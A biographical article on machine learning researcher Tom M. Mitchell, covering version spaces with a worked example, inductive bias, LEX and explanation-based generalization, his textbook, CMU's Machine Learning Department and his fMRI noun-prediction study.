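# Tom M. Mitchell: a career in machine learning, from version spaces to Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department

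## Stanford and version spaces, 1973 to 1979

Tom M. Mitchell (born 1951) is an American computer scientist who studies machine learning, in which computer programs improve at a task through experience, usually by generalizing from examples. He is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, where he was the first head of what the university calls the world's first Machine Learning Department. As a doctoral student in the 1970s, he invented version spaces, a method for tracking every rule that still fits the examples a program has seen.

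Mitchell earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then a doctorate in the same subject at Stanford, with a minor in computer science, according to Spice (2018), in *Mitchell Named CMU’s Interim Dean of School of Computer Science*. The profile *Tom Mitchell* on ExpertFile, a directory of academic experts, dates the degrees to 1973 and 1979. His adviser at Stanford was Bruce Buchanan, who was building programs that learned rules of chemistry from laboratory data.

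### From perceptrons to Meta-DENDRAL

At Stanford, Mitchell worked on concept learning. A teacher shows a program examples of a category (positive examples) and things outside it (negative examples), and the program must find a general rule that sorts new cases correctly.

In the 1960s many researchers worked on problems of this kind with the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell had introduced in the 1950s. A perceptron stores what it has learned as numbers, which are the strengths of the connections between its inputs and outputs. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs match the labels. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, in which they proved that a network with one layer of such units, the only kind anyone then knew how to train, can represent only linear functions. No choice of connection strengths lets it compute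 even "exclusive or", which is one when exactly one of two inputs is one, and zero otherwise.

In *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (2026), a recorded lecture, Mitchell recalled that the book "put the kibosh" on perceptron research. A year later, Patrick Winston, one of Minsky's doctoral students, offered a way forward with a program that learned symbolic descriptions instead of numbers. Winston fed it line drawings of arches and non-arches, one at a time. The program built up a description of an arch's parts and their relations: two blocks that do not touch each other and together support a roof of any shape. Symbolic learning of this kind dominated the 1970s.

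Stanford's Meta-DENDRAL grew out of Heuristic DENDRAL, a program that used existing chemical theory to explain experimental data. In *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL*, Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg pointed out that such a program needs a scientific theory but does nothing to form one, and they presented Meta-DENDRAL as a first step towards automating theory formation. The data came from mass spectrometers, which break molecules apart and record the fragments. Each rule Meta-DENDRAL learned described a small arrangement of atoms within a molecule and predicted which bonds in that arrangement were likely to break. With enough such rules, a chemist could predict the spectrum of a molecule that nobody had measured.

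The program's best-known success was limited to one small class of steroids, the keto androstanes. Buchanan told Mitchell that the team had fewer than a dozen spectra, all from this class. The program used them to extract rules for how a new member of the class would fragment, and the team published the rules in a refereed chemistry journal. To Buchanan's knowledge, no journal had published the output of a symbolic learning program before. Mitchell built his thesis around the same data.

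### The 1977 paper

Many rules can fit a handful of spectra. A program that keeps only one current hypothesis (a candidate general rule to explain its examples) has to choose among them, and it may choose wrongly. If it does, it must backtrack, recover the alternatives it passed over and retest them against the old examples.

*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977), a six-page conference paper, describes a program that keeps every hypothesis that agrees with all the examples so far, instead of picking one. Mitchell named this set the version space because it holds every version of the rule that is still plausible. He updated it with a procedure he named candidate elimination, which removes any hypothesis that conflicts with a new example.

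Doing this literally would mean listing every hypothesis in the language and crossing them off one by one, which is impractical for any language of realistic size. Mitchell avoided this by using the fact that hypotheses can be ordered by generality. One hypothesis is at least as general as another if it covers every case that the other covers. "Sunny days" is more general than "sunny days with strong wind". The ordering is only partial. Neither "sunny days with strong wind" nor "sunny days with cool water" is more general than the other, because each covers days that the other leaves out. Mitchell did not discover this ordering, and in his later textbook he credits Gordon Plotkin with an early formal treatment of it in 1970 and 1971, and Herbert Simon and Glenn Lea with an early account of learning as a search through hypotheses in 1973.

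What he did with the ordering was to store only the two edges of the version space. The specific boundary, S, contains its most specific hypotheses, and the general boundary, G, its most general ones. Writing g ≥ h for "g is at least as general as h", the version space is then the set of all hypotheses h for which

g ≥ h ≥ s, for some g in G and some s in S.

Every hypothesis between the boundaries S and G belongs to the version space because it classifies every training example correctly. It is more general than some member of S, which covers all the positive examples, so it covers them too. It is also more specific than some member of G, which covers none of the negative examples, so it covers none of them either. Mitchell discussed the use of version spaces in Meta-DENDRAL, where each hypothesis is a rule about which bonds in a molecule will break.

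The two kinds of example push on opposite edges.

- A positive example makes S more general. The program replaces any member of S that fails to cover the example with the least general hypotheses that do cover it, as long as they still lie below some member of G. It also deletes any member of G that fails to cover the example.
- A negative example makes G more specific. The program replaces any member of G that wrongly covers the example with the most general hypotheses that exclude it, as long as they still lie above some member of S. It also deletes any member of S that covers the example.

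After either step, the program removes from S any member that is more general than another, and from G any member that is more specific than another.

Backtracking never arises, because no deletion ever needs undoing: a hypothesis that gets one example wrong will go on getting it wrong whatever comes later. Nor does the program have to store its old examples. S already sums up the positive ones and G the negative ones. The order of presentation makes no difference to the result either, since the final version space is simply the set of hypotheses that agree with all the examples, and that set is the same in whatever sequence they arrive. (The boundaries along the way do depend on the sequence, and so does their size.)

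Mitchell developed the method in full in his thesis, *Version Spaces: An Approach to Concept Learning*, which bibliographies date to either 1978 or 1979. Stanford issued the text as report STAN-CS-78-711, and the "78" fits the earlier date. A list of Stanford reports in SAILDART (1979), an archive of old Stanford computer files, marks it as a thesis of 216 pages. The degree dates from 1979, the year given on the microfiche edition of Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1979) and in Mitchell's own citations of the thesis.

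### Four days of sport

Chemistry is awkward to use as a demonstration, and most students have instead met version spaces through a toy problem in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Mitchell's 1997 textbook. The program is given four example days and has to learn from them on which days a man named Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport.

| Attribute | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
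|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | Sunny | Sunny | Rainy | Sunny |
| Air | Warm | Warm | Cold | Warm |
| Humidity | Normal | High | High | High |
| Wind | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Water | Warm | Warm | Warm | Cool |
| Forecast | Same | Same | Change | Change |
| Enjoys it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A hypothesis is a list of six constraints, one for each attribute in the order of the table. Each constraint is either a required value or a question mark, which means any value is allowed. So (?, Cold, High, ?, ?, ?) is the hypothesis that Aldo enjoys only cold, humid days. One further hypothesis, written here as "none", covers no days. The sky can take three values (sunny, cloudy or rainy) and each other attribute can take two, which makes 96 possible days and 1 + 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 973 distinct hypotheses.

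| After day | S | G | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 973 |
| 1 | (Sunny, Warm, Normal, Strong, Warm, Same) | (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 64 |
| 2 | (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, Warm, Same) | (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 32 |
| 3 | (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, Warm, Same) | (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, Same) | 28 |
| 4 | (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?) | (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?) | 6 |

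Day 1 is positive, so S changes from "none" to the least general hypothesis that covers the day, an exact description of it. Each remaining hypothesis keeps or relaxes each of the six values in that description, so there are 2⁶ = 64 of them. Day 2 is also positive and differs from day 1 only in humidity, so the humidity constraint in S becomes a question mark and the number of remaining hypotheses halves to 32.

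Day 3 is the negative example. The single member of G covers every day, so the program has to make it just specific enough to exclude day 3, which was rainy, cold and humid, with a changing forecast. Requiring any one of a sunny sky, warm air or an unchanged forecast would do this. Requiring normal humidity would also exclude day 3, but it would exclude day 2 as well, which Aldo enjoyed. The program can reject this option without rechecking day 2, because (?, ?, Normal, ?, ?, ?) is not more general than S.

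On day 4 Aldo enjoys himself although the water is cool and the forecast is changing, so S drops its constraints on water and forecast. The member of G that requires an unchanged forecast does not cover the day and is removed. It cannot be generalized instead, because any more general hypothesis would cover a negative example.

Six hypotheses survive:

- (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?), which is S
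- (Sunny, ?, ?, Strong, ?, ?)
- (Sunny, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?)
- (?, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?)
- (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?), in G
- (?, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?), in G

The rule requires some combination of sunny sky, warm air and strong wind. It cannot require strong wind alone, because the wind was also strong on day 3.

### Knowing when to stop, and what to ask

S and G still differ after four days, so the examples have not fully determined Aldo's taste. Learning is complete when the two boundaries shrink to the same single hypothesis. Mitchell describes version spaces as the first symbolic learning algorithm with a proof that it would converge, and one that could also detect when it had converged. The guarantee holds only if the labels are free of errors and the language contains a hypothesis that describes the concept correctly. The second condition is the kind of assumption that Mitchell came to call inductive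 bias.

A version space is useful even while it still contains several hypotheses. Aldo has had no sunny, warm day of normal humidity with strong wind, cool water and a changing forecast, but all six hypotheses cover such a day, so the program can answer "yes" as safely as if it had finished learning. It can do this without checking all six, because a day that satisfies every member of S is certainly positive. A day that satisfies no member of G is certainly negative. Two of the hypotheses cover a sunny but cold day with strong wind and four do not, so the program could go with the majority or decline to answer.

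The program can also use disagreement among the hypotheses to choose its next question, if it may describe a day and ask the teacher to label it. It would learn nothing from a day on which all six hypotheses agree. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* proposes a sunny, warm day with light wind, which satisfies exactly the three hypotheses that don't specify the wind. If the teacher answers "yes", those three remain; if "no", the other three do. When each question splits the version space evenly, the program needs only about log₂ N questions to single out one hypothesis from N, which means at most three for the six here. It needs more when no even split exists. Mitchell compares this way of choosing questions to the game of twenty questions. Researchers now call it active learning, and it is useful when labels are hard to obtain, such as when each one requires a laboratory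 experiment.

### Noise, swollen boundaries and Hirsh's repairs

In the 1997 chapter, Mitchell wrote that the method's poor performance on noisy data limits its practical use, and he recommended it mainly as a framework for thinking about learning.

Noise is a problem because deletions are permanent. This makes backtracking unnecessary, but it also means that a single wrong label removes the correct hypothesis for good. Suppose someone records day 2 as a "no". Days 1 and 2 differ only in humidity, so G shrinks at once to (?, ?, Normal, ?, ?, ?). Day 4, a humid day that Aldo enjoyed, then eliminates that hypothesis too and leaves the version space empty. An empty version space shows that something is wrong, but not which label is wrong, or whether any is. Correct labels also empty the version space if the language cannot express the concept. If Aldo likes sunny days and cloudy days but not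 rainy ones, no list of six constraints can describe that, and three suitably chosen examples are enough to empty the space. In his thesis, Mitchell offered a partial remedy, an extension that tolerates a predetermined number of wrong labels.

The other weakness is that G can grow very large. Day 3 already expanded it from one hypothesis to three. If a positive example is followed by negative examples that each differ from it in just two attributes, and no attribute appears in more than one pair, the program can exclude each negative example by requiring the positive example's value for either attribute. Each negative example therefore doubles G. After twenty of them, G holds more than a million hypotheses, while S never holds more than one. David Haussler showed in 1988 that such exponential growth can occur even when the hypotheses are simple lists of constraints.

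Haym Hirsh worked on both problems in the 1990s. Hirsh (1992), in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, got around the second by keeping S but replacing G with a list of the negative examples, which grows by one entry per negative example. Nothing is lost, because G only summarized those examples, and the program can work out what it needs on demand. To decide whether a rainy, cold day with light wind could be positive, for instance, it loosens S just far enough to cover that day. The result, (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?), also covers day 3, a known negative, so no surviving hypothesis can cover the new day and the answer is "no". For languages like Haussler's, Hirsh proved that the running time grows only polynomially with the amount of data, even in the worst case.

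Noisy data was a harder problem. Hirsh (1994), in *Generalizing Version Spaces*, called the original method a landmark but "fundamentally limited" because it required strict agreement with the data. Hirsh's alternative gives each piece of information its own version space and then intersects them all. For ordinary examples without errors, the result is the same as in candidate elimination. But an example's version space can also include hypotheses that don't strictly fit the example. If a measurement could be off by one degree, the space can include every hypothesis that would be correct for some reading within a degree of the recorded one, so an error that small no longer eliminates the correct rule. The method can also use ambiguous examples and prior knowledge of the subject. As Hirsh acknowledged, it solves the noise problem only partly, because it needs a known bound on the error. A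 wrong label with no such bound still eliminates the correct rule.

This version of the method still relied on boundary sets. In *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997) dropped S as well as G. They relied instead on a simpler test of whether any hypothesis in the language agrees with a given set of examples. A program that can perform this test can classify a new case by trying both labels on it. If only one label is compatible with the earlier examples, the program assigns that label. The approach extends to languages in which the boundaries would be infinite or would not exist.

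## Rutgers, the move to Carnegie Mellon and the textbook, 1978 to 1997

Mitchell began teaching computer science at Rutgers University in New Jersey in 1978, the year before he formally received his doctorate, and rose from assistant to associate professor. His earlier work on version spaces showed how a program could keep track of every rule that fits its examples. At Rutgers he studied what a program must assume before it can learn from examples, and how far knowledge can replace them.

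### The 1980 workshop

In 1980 Mitchell organized the first workshop on machine learning with Jaime Carbonell, then an assistant professor at CMU, and Ryszard Michalski, a more senior professor at Illinois. They held it at CMU. Tom Dietterich, who attended as Michalski's student, later told Mitchell that the field at the time was "really chaotic". Dietterich said there were probably thirty people in the room and thirty completely different talks.

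Both men thought Ross Quinlan's talk the most interesting. While on sabbatical at Stanford, Quinlan had sat in on a course in which Donald Michie challenged the class to predict wins in a simple chess endgame, king and rook against king and knight. Quinlan responded with ID3, a program that learns a decision tree. To classify a position, one starts at the root of the tree, follows the branch that matches each feature tested, and reads the answer off the leaf. ID3 got about 95% of positions right at first, and 100% a year later. By 2010, in Mitchell's estimate, decision trees were probably among the most widely used commercial methods in machine learning.

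Dietterich also remembered that researchers then believed each learning problem had a right answer, a particular logical expression that the program ought to find. Programs often returned a different expression that fitted the training data just as well. Researchers had no settled idea of holding back examples for testing, so it was hard to say what, if anything, was wrong with that expression.

The three organizers later edited the field's early collections: *Machine Learning: An Artificial Intelligence Approach* in 1983, then its second volume and *Machine Learning: A Guide to Current Research* in 1986.

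### Why a learner needs a bias

In *An analysis of generalization as search problem* (Mitchell, 1979), a Rutgers report, Mitchell treated concept learning as a search through a space of hypotheses. He sorted existing programs by search strategy and compared what each strategy could do and how much computation it took. The argument is best known from his 1982 journal article in *Artificial Intelligence*, "Generalization as Search". He classed Winston's arch program as a depth-first search, which follows one hypothesis at a time. Another kind of program keeps all the most specific hypotheses but must check each revision against old negative examples, a step that candidate elimination does not need.

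Mitchell argued in a 1980 report that a learner cannot generalize at all if its search space includes every possible hypothesis. Leaving some out carries a risk, though, because a search can find only what is in the space.

Aldo's water sport shows why. There are 96 possible days, and lists of six constraints can describe only 973 different sets of them. If any set of days is allowed as a hypothesis, there are 2⁹⁶ hypotheses, and four labelled days leave 2⁹² of them, or about 5 × 10²⁷. For any day the program has not seen, each remaining hypothesis that includes the day can be paired with one that excludes it but is otherwise identical, and both fit the four examples. Exactly half of the remaining hypotheses therefore include the day, so the vote is tied. More examples do not break the tie on unseen days. Even after 95 labelled days, two hypotheses remain, and they differ on the last day.

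The restricted language can break such ties because it cannot express most of the twins. This restriction is an inductive bias, an assumption beyond the data that the learner needs to classify unseen cases. In a later survey of research on bias, Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. A preference for simple hypotheses would also count. Mitchell credits David Hume with arguing persuasively in the eighteenth century that nobody can generalize from examples without some further assumption.

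How much difference does a bias make? Leslie Valiant opened a way to calculate this in 1984, by assuming that training examples and later test cases come at random from the same source. Take a hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it agrees with m random examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the language has |H| hypotheses, the chance that any hypothesis this bad survives is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, and this is no more than δ once

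m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For the 973 hypotheses about Aldo, 99 examples are enough for an error of at most 10% with a 5% risk of failure. For the 2⁹⁶ unrestricted hypotheses, the formula gives 696 examples, although there are only 96 different days.

### LEX

Mitchell's best-known program at Rutgers, LEX, learned to solve integrals by practising. *Learning by Experimentation* (Mitchell, Utgoff and Banerji, 1983), a chapter in the first edited volume, describes the program. LEX started with the legal moves of integral calculus, such as integration by parts or taking a constant outside the integral sign, but with no guidance on when each move was worth making. For each move it learned a heuristic, a rule describing the integrals on which the move helps. A typical heuristic was to try integration by parts on a polynomial multiplied by a trigonometric function.

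No teacher labelled LEX's moves as good or bad. A solution takes several steps, so the program had to work out which of them led to success or failure. *Learning from Solution Paths*, a 1982 article by Sleeman, Langley and Mitchell, compares LEX with three similar programs and explains that LEX handled this problem by learning only after it had solved an integral completely. Steps on the path to the solution became positive examples. Steps that led off the path were candidates for negative examples, but they might also have led to a solution, so LEX first did a limited amount of extra search on them, in proportion to the effort that the known solution had taken. Pat Langley's program SAGE treated such steps as errors straight away.

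LEX kept a version space for every heuristic. Suppose it solves ∫3x cos x dx by parts. The specific boundary then holds a heuristic that applies only to that integral, and the general boundary holds one that applies to any product of two functions. If the same move later solves ∫3x sin x dx, the specific boundary widens to 3x times any trigonometric function. LEX could use a heuristic long before the boundaries met, by checking what proportion of the remaining versions matched the current integral. This made it less likely to reach a dead end by following a partly learned heuristic.

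Mitchell won the Computers and Thought Award in 1983, which the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gives to outstanding young scientists in the field. Winston had won it ten years earlier. The US National Science Foundation gave Mitchell a Presidential Young Investigator Award in 1984.

### Learning from one example

LEX generalized by comparing solved integrals, although it could have used the rules of calculus to work out why a move had worked. A successor, LEX2, did this. Several other groups were building programs that explained their examples in a similar way, and Gerald DeJong had introduced the term "explanation-based generalization" in 1981. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) proposed a single method that covered these programs. The method learns a general rule from one example by using prior knowledge to prove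 that the example is an instance of the concept.

One of their illustrations concerns when it is safe to stack one object on another. The program receives four things:

- **A goal concept.** It is safe to stack x on y if y is not fragile, or if x is lighter than y.
- **One positive example.** A red box with volume 1 and density 0.1 sits safely on a blue end table.
- **A domain theory.** Weight is volume times density, an object is lighter than another if its weight is less, and an end table weighs 5 by default.
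- **An operationality criterion.** The learned rule may use only features that are easy to check, such as volume, density and type of object. Without this condition there would be nothing to learn, because the goal concept is already a correct definition of itself.

The program first proves that the example is safe. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter, and stacking it is safe. The proof uses the box's volume and density and the fact that the other object is an end table. It doesn't use the colours, so the program drops them.

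The program then works backwards through the proof to find out how far the particular numbers can change before a step fails. Stacking is safe if x is lighter than y. For x to be lighter, its weight must be less than y's. The weight of x is its volume times its density, and the weight of y is 5 if y is an end table. The result is a general rule:

*If y is an end table and volume(x) × density(x) < 5, it is safe to stack x on y.*

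A program that learned by comparing examples would have had to test many simpler conditions, such as those about colour or owner, before reaching a product of two features. Here the product comes directly from the proof. But the rule is narrower than the goal concept. It leaves out sturdy supports that can carry something heavier than themselves, and all furniture except end tables, because the proof for this example did not involve them.

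The method works the same way on integrals. Taking the 7 out of ∫7x² dx is useful because it leaves ∫x² dx, which the power rule solves. Working backwards from the solution, the program learns that this step is useful for any constant times any power of x except x⁻¹.

Working backwards can also turn up a condition that the program's language has no term for. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (1982), Utgoff and Mitchell had already pointed out that a program with a fixed language cannot learn a concept the language cannot describe, and had suggested letting the program extend its language. Paul Utgoff, Mitchell's doctoral student, built a part of LEX called STABB that did this. In one case it arrived at the odd integers, which it defined as the numbers *x* for which (*x* − 1)/2 is an integer.

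Because every rule follows from the domain theory, one can object that the program learns nothing it did not already know. Mitchell and colleagues accepted this but thought it misleading. The rules of chess determine the best strategy, but knowing them does not make someone a good player. In principle the program does not need examples, but examples help it identify which consequences are worth deriving. A program with only a definition of "cup" could spend its time working out designs for cups that will never be made.

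Its dependence on the domain theory is the more serious weakness. The theory has to be correct and complete enough to support proofs, and the proofs have to be short enough to find. Nobody can prove from economic theory why a particular share doubled in price within a year. The rules of chess are a complete theory, but proving from them that an opening move is good would take an impossible amount of computation. Even the stacking theory can contradict itself, since it gives an end table a default weight of 5 and also lets the program calculate a different weight from the table's volume and density. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that it is unrealistic to assume such a strong theory for most real-world learning tasks, though they thought chess and circuit design were exceptions.

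One remedy they discussed was to generalize each example by explanation and then pass the results to a version space. This should converge faster than candidate elimination on raw examples, but it reintroduces inductive leaps and the need for a bias. DeJong's group at Illinois had other criticisms, including that the framework did not handle learning by observation well, and proposed an alternative method in the journal's next issue.

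### A course with Newell and Hinton

By the spring of 1986 Mitchell was in Pittsburgh for a year as a visiting professor at CMU. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked him to help teach a course on architectures for intelligent agents, which Geoffrey Hinton also taught.

Newell and Hinton had very different ideas of how a machine should learn. With his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, Newell was building Soar, a single agent meant to handle the full range of human tasks. Whenever Soar solved a subproblem, it worked out the general conditions under which the same solution would apply, a method close to explanation-based generalization. Hinton was training neural networks with several layers, which avoided the limit that Minsky and Papert had proved for single-layer networks. In one experiment, a network learned the relations in some family trees from 104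 facts, with eight more held back for testing. Given the first two terms of a fact, it had to predict the third. Hinton now says that large language models use the same idea on a far larger scale.

Mitchell called the course "one of the best experiences of my career up to that point" and a large part of why he stayed at CMU, where he became a professor. Hinton left for Toronto about a year after Mitchell arrived.

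### Doctoral students

By 1999, six of Mitchell's students had earned doctorates at Rutgers and nine at CMU, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctoral advisers. Several became prominent researchers.

| Student | Doctorate | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Utgoff | Rutgers, 1984 | Work on inductive bias; taught at the University of Massachusetts Amherst |
| Sridhar Mahadevan | Rutgers, 1990 | Reinforcement learning; also taught at Amherst |
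| Prasad Tadepalli | Rutgers, 1990 | Professor at Oregon State University |
| Oren Etzioni | CMU, 1991 | Professor at the University of Washington; first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI |
| Long-Ji Lin | CMU, 1992 | Experience replay, in which a program relearns from stored past experience; DeepMind later used it in its Atari-playing programs |
| Rich Caruana | CMU, 1998 | Multitask learning; later, at Microsoft Research, medical models that doctors can inspect |
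| Geoffrey Gordon | CMU, 1999 | Professor in CMU's Machine Learning Department |

The others were Heiner Biesel, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli at Rutgers, and Ming Tan, Alan Christiansen, John Cheng, Lonnie Chrisman and Dayne Freitag at CMU.

Sebastian Thrun, who later led Stanford's winning team in the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless cars and started Google's self-driving project, worked with Mitchell at CMU while earning a doctorate in Germany. Two academic family trees, Neurotree's *Tom Michael Mitchell* and the Mathematics Genealogy Project, list him as Mitchell's graduate student, but the Mathematics Genealogy Project gives the degree as a 1995 doctorate from the University of Bonn. Thrun was therefore never formally Mitchell's doctoral student at CMU, and "collaborator and outside advisee" is probably the fairest description. Together they tried to repair the main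 weakness of explanation-based generalization by replacing the hand-written domain theory with neural networks trained on earlier tasks. Andrew McCallum, whom the same database also lists under Mitchell, took a doctorate at Rochester in 1995 and then came to CMU as a postdoctoral researcher.

### The textbook

McGraw-Hill published Mitchell's *Machine Learning* in 1997. (Some online biographies give 1977, when he was still a doctoral student.) The book defines a program as learning from experience E if its performance at a class of tasks T, as measured by a performance measure P, gets better with E.

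For a program that learns checkers, T is playing the game, P is the share of games it wins, and E could be practice games against itself. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote such a program in the 1950s, and after eight to ten hours of practice it could beat him. The definition doesn't specify how the program improves, so it covers both Samuel's numerical scores for board positions and LEX's symbolic heuristics. It excludes a program that stores data without getting better at anything.

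The book's thirteen chapters cover most of the field as it stood at the time. The early chapters introduce the subject and then cover version spaces, decision trees, neural networks, the statistics of testing a hypothesis, Bayesian methods, and the theory that grew out of Valiant's work. Later chapters deal with learning by comparing new cases with stored ones, genetic algorithms, sets of rules, explanation-based learning and its combination with learning from data, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties.

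It became a standard university text. Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville still used its definition of learning in 2016 to introduce machine learning in their own textbook, *Deep Learning*. Other parts of the book dated quickly. It has no chapter on support vector machines, a classification method that became very popular within a few years, and its neural networks are tiny by later standards. Mitchell has since put draft chapters for a second edition online, including one on naive Bayes and logistic regression, two simple statistical classification methods.

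## The Machine Learning Department, brain imaging and NELL, 1997 to 2016

In 1997, the year his textbook came out, Mitchell and the statistician Stephen Fienberg founded the Center for Automated Learning and Discovery (CALD) at CMU. It became the Machine Learning Department in 2006, with Mitchell as its head. While running it, he worked on two projects that reached a wider public: a model that predicted people's brain activity from statistics about words, and NELL, a program that read web pages continuously.

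### From centre to department

Machine learning and statistics had developed separately. Mitchell later found it remarkable that researchers in his field worked through most of the 1980s without noticing that statistics existed. Michael Jordan, a Berkeley professor who worked in both fields, told him the two had been "way too separate". As a result, people invented some things twice. Leo Breiman developed ensemble methods, in which many classifiers vote on each case, in the statistics literature, and machine learning researchers came up with them independently. Jordan also thought each field needed the other's approach. Machine learning researchers wanted to build systems that did impressive things, while statisticians wanted to know how far they could trust an answer, as in a clinical trial.

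By the 1990s many machine learning researchers were adopting probabilistic methods, and CALD brought the two groups at CMU together. Most of its first members came from the Statistics Department and the School of Computer Science, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning @ CMU*, and others came from philosophy, engineering, business and biology. A job advertisement on KDnuggets, a data-mining news site, shows that CALD had 16 industrial sponsors by 2000.

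CALD gradually became a department. It started a master's programme in knowledge discovery and data mining in 1999 and a doctoral programme in computational and statistical learning in 2002. Once it had students, it began to hire its own faculty. In the spring of 2006 its members asked the university to make it a department, and the university agreed.

CMU's pages give different dates for the formation of CALD. *Reinventing Education Based on Data and What Works, Since 1955*, the university's timeline of education research, puts it in 1995, under Mitchell. The department's own history and Spice both give 1997. The later date is more likely to be right because it comes from the department itself and matches the list of directors, which starts in 1997.

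That list also shows a break in Mitchell's leadership. Iriondo's *History of the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon* reproduces an older CMU page that gives Mitchell's terms as 1997 to 1999 and 2002 to 2015, with Fienberg in charge in 2000 and 2001. Spice writes that Mitchell led the department until 2016. Both could be right if he handed over around the turn of the year. Geoffrey Gordon, his former doctoral student, was interim head in 2016, and Manuela Veloso took over later that year.

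### Does machine learning need its own department?

In July 2006, Mitchell made the case for machine learning as a scientific field in a short white paper, *The Discipline of Machine Learning*. He argued that a scientific field is defined by the central question it studies. For machine learning, he wrote, that question is how to build computer systems that improve automatically with experience, and what fundamental laws govern all learning processes.

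He compared this question with those of the two parent fields. The question for computer science is how to build machines that solve problems, and which problems are too hard for any machine to solve efficiently. For statistics, it is what one can infer from data and a set of modelling assumptions, and how reliably. In his account, computer scientists had mostly studied how people program computers by hand, whereas machine learning researchers wanted computers to program themselves. Statisticians had mostly studied which conclusions the data support. Machine learning researchers also study computational questions, such as which algorithms can handle the data in a reasonable time and how to combine several learning tasks in one system. Because his question for machine learning covers *all* learning processes, it includes learning by people and animals.

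John Langford, a machine learning researcher with a CMU doctorate, discussed the white paper in a blog post, *The Machine Learning Department*. He approved of the new name, since very few people think of themselves as "Automated Learner and Discoverers", but he was less sure that the field's questions were distinct from those of statistics. The two cultures plainly differed, with machine learning researchers publishing mainly at large conferences and statisticians in slower journals. Their core problems had also differed in the past. But a number of statisticians were already doing machine learning, and Langford thought it plausible that statistics departments would eventually adopt its problems, which would remove the reason for a separate department.

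Practical reasons eventually persuaded him. A department can choose its own students, faculty and courses. Its students could spend their time on learning theory and programming instead of the computer architecture and graphics that a computer science degree might require, or the measure theory that a statistics degree might require. Langford would have preferred people to learn everything from both fields, but he accepted that few could.

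Some of his readers were not convinced. One asked why machine learning deserved a department more than graphics or algorithms did. Others worried that narrowly trained students would not understand the fields where they might apply their methods, or that new barriers would cut machine learning off from useful ideas elsewhere in computing. Another reader thought the risk was small because CMU was offering only graduate degrees, so students would already have a broad education. The practical case for the department doesn't depend on Mitchell's argument about a defining question. Jordan rejected the idea that machine learning was a brand new field, and called machine learning and statistics "two sides of the same coin".

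CMU's claim to have been first has also grown. In the announcement of 30 March 2006, as excerpted in KDnuggets' *Carnegie Mellon Establishes Nation’s First Machine Learning Department* (2006), CMU claimed only the first in the nation, but it now claims the world's first. The claim is about university departments devoted to machine learning, not about where the subject was first studied or taught, and Langford accepted it in that sense. Spice also credits CMU with the first doctoral programme in machine learning, but the department, in its own history, says only that its degree programmes were "among the first".

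### Predicting brain activity from text

In a set of slides called *Raising a Computer*, Mitchell split his research bets evenly between brain imaging studies of language and a program that would learn to read the web.

The brain research used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. By 2003 Mitchell and his students were training classifiers to recognize a person's mental state from fMRI images, as the titles in ML Anthology's *Mitchell, Tom M* show. Such a classifier can recognize only the states it was trained on. In 2008 Mitchell, the CMU psychologist Marcel Just and five others tried to predict brain activity for words that the model had no scans for. They reported the results in *Science*, in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns* (Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues, 2008).

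Nine adults lay in a scanner and looked at 60 line drawings of objects, each labelled with its noun. The objects came from twelve categories, such as animals, tools, vegetables and vehicles, with five in each. Each drawing appeared for three seconds while the participants thought about the object's properties, which for a castle might be cold, knights and stone. They had chosen the properties beforehand so that they would think of the same ones each time. The researchers showed the whole set six times and averaged the six brain images for each noun.

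The model started with Google's published counts of word sequences from more than a trillion words of web pages. The researchers used these counts to measure how often the noun for each of the 60 objects occurs within five words of each of 25 verbs. They chose verbs for sensing, moving and handling things, such as "see", "taste", "push" and "wear", because existing theories held that the brain represents objects partly through the senses and actions involved with them. After scaling, "celery" scores 0.84 for "eat", 0.35 for "taste" and 0.32 for "fill".

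An fMRI image is made up of thousands of small blocks called voxels. The model predicts the activity *y* of each voxel for a word *w* as a weighted sum of the 25 scores:

y = c₁f₁(w) + c₂f₂(w) + … + c₂₅f₂₅(w)

Here f₁(w) is the word's score for the first verb, and c₁ is how much that verb raises or lowers activity in the voxel. The researchers estimated these weights separately for each person by regression on the scans. With the weights, the model can predict a complete brain image for a new noun from its text scores alone.

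To test the model, the researchers trained it on 58 of the nouns and had it predict images for the other two. They then checked whether the predictions matched the two real images better when paired correctly than when swapped. They repeated the test for every possible pair of nouns.

| Test on nouns left out of training | Average result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Match two nouns to two images | 77% | 50% |
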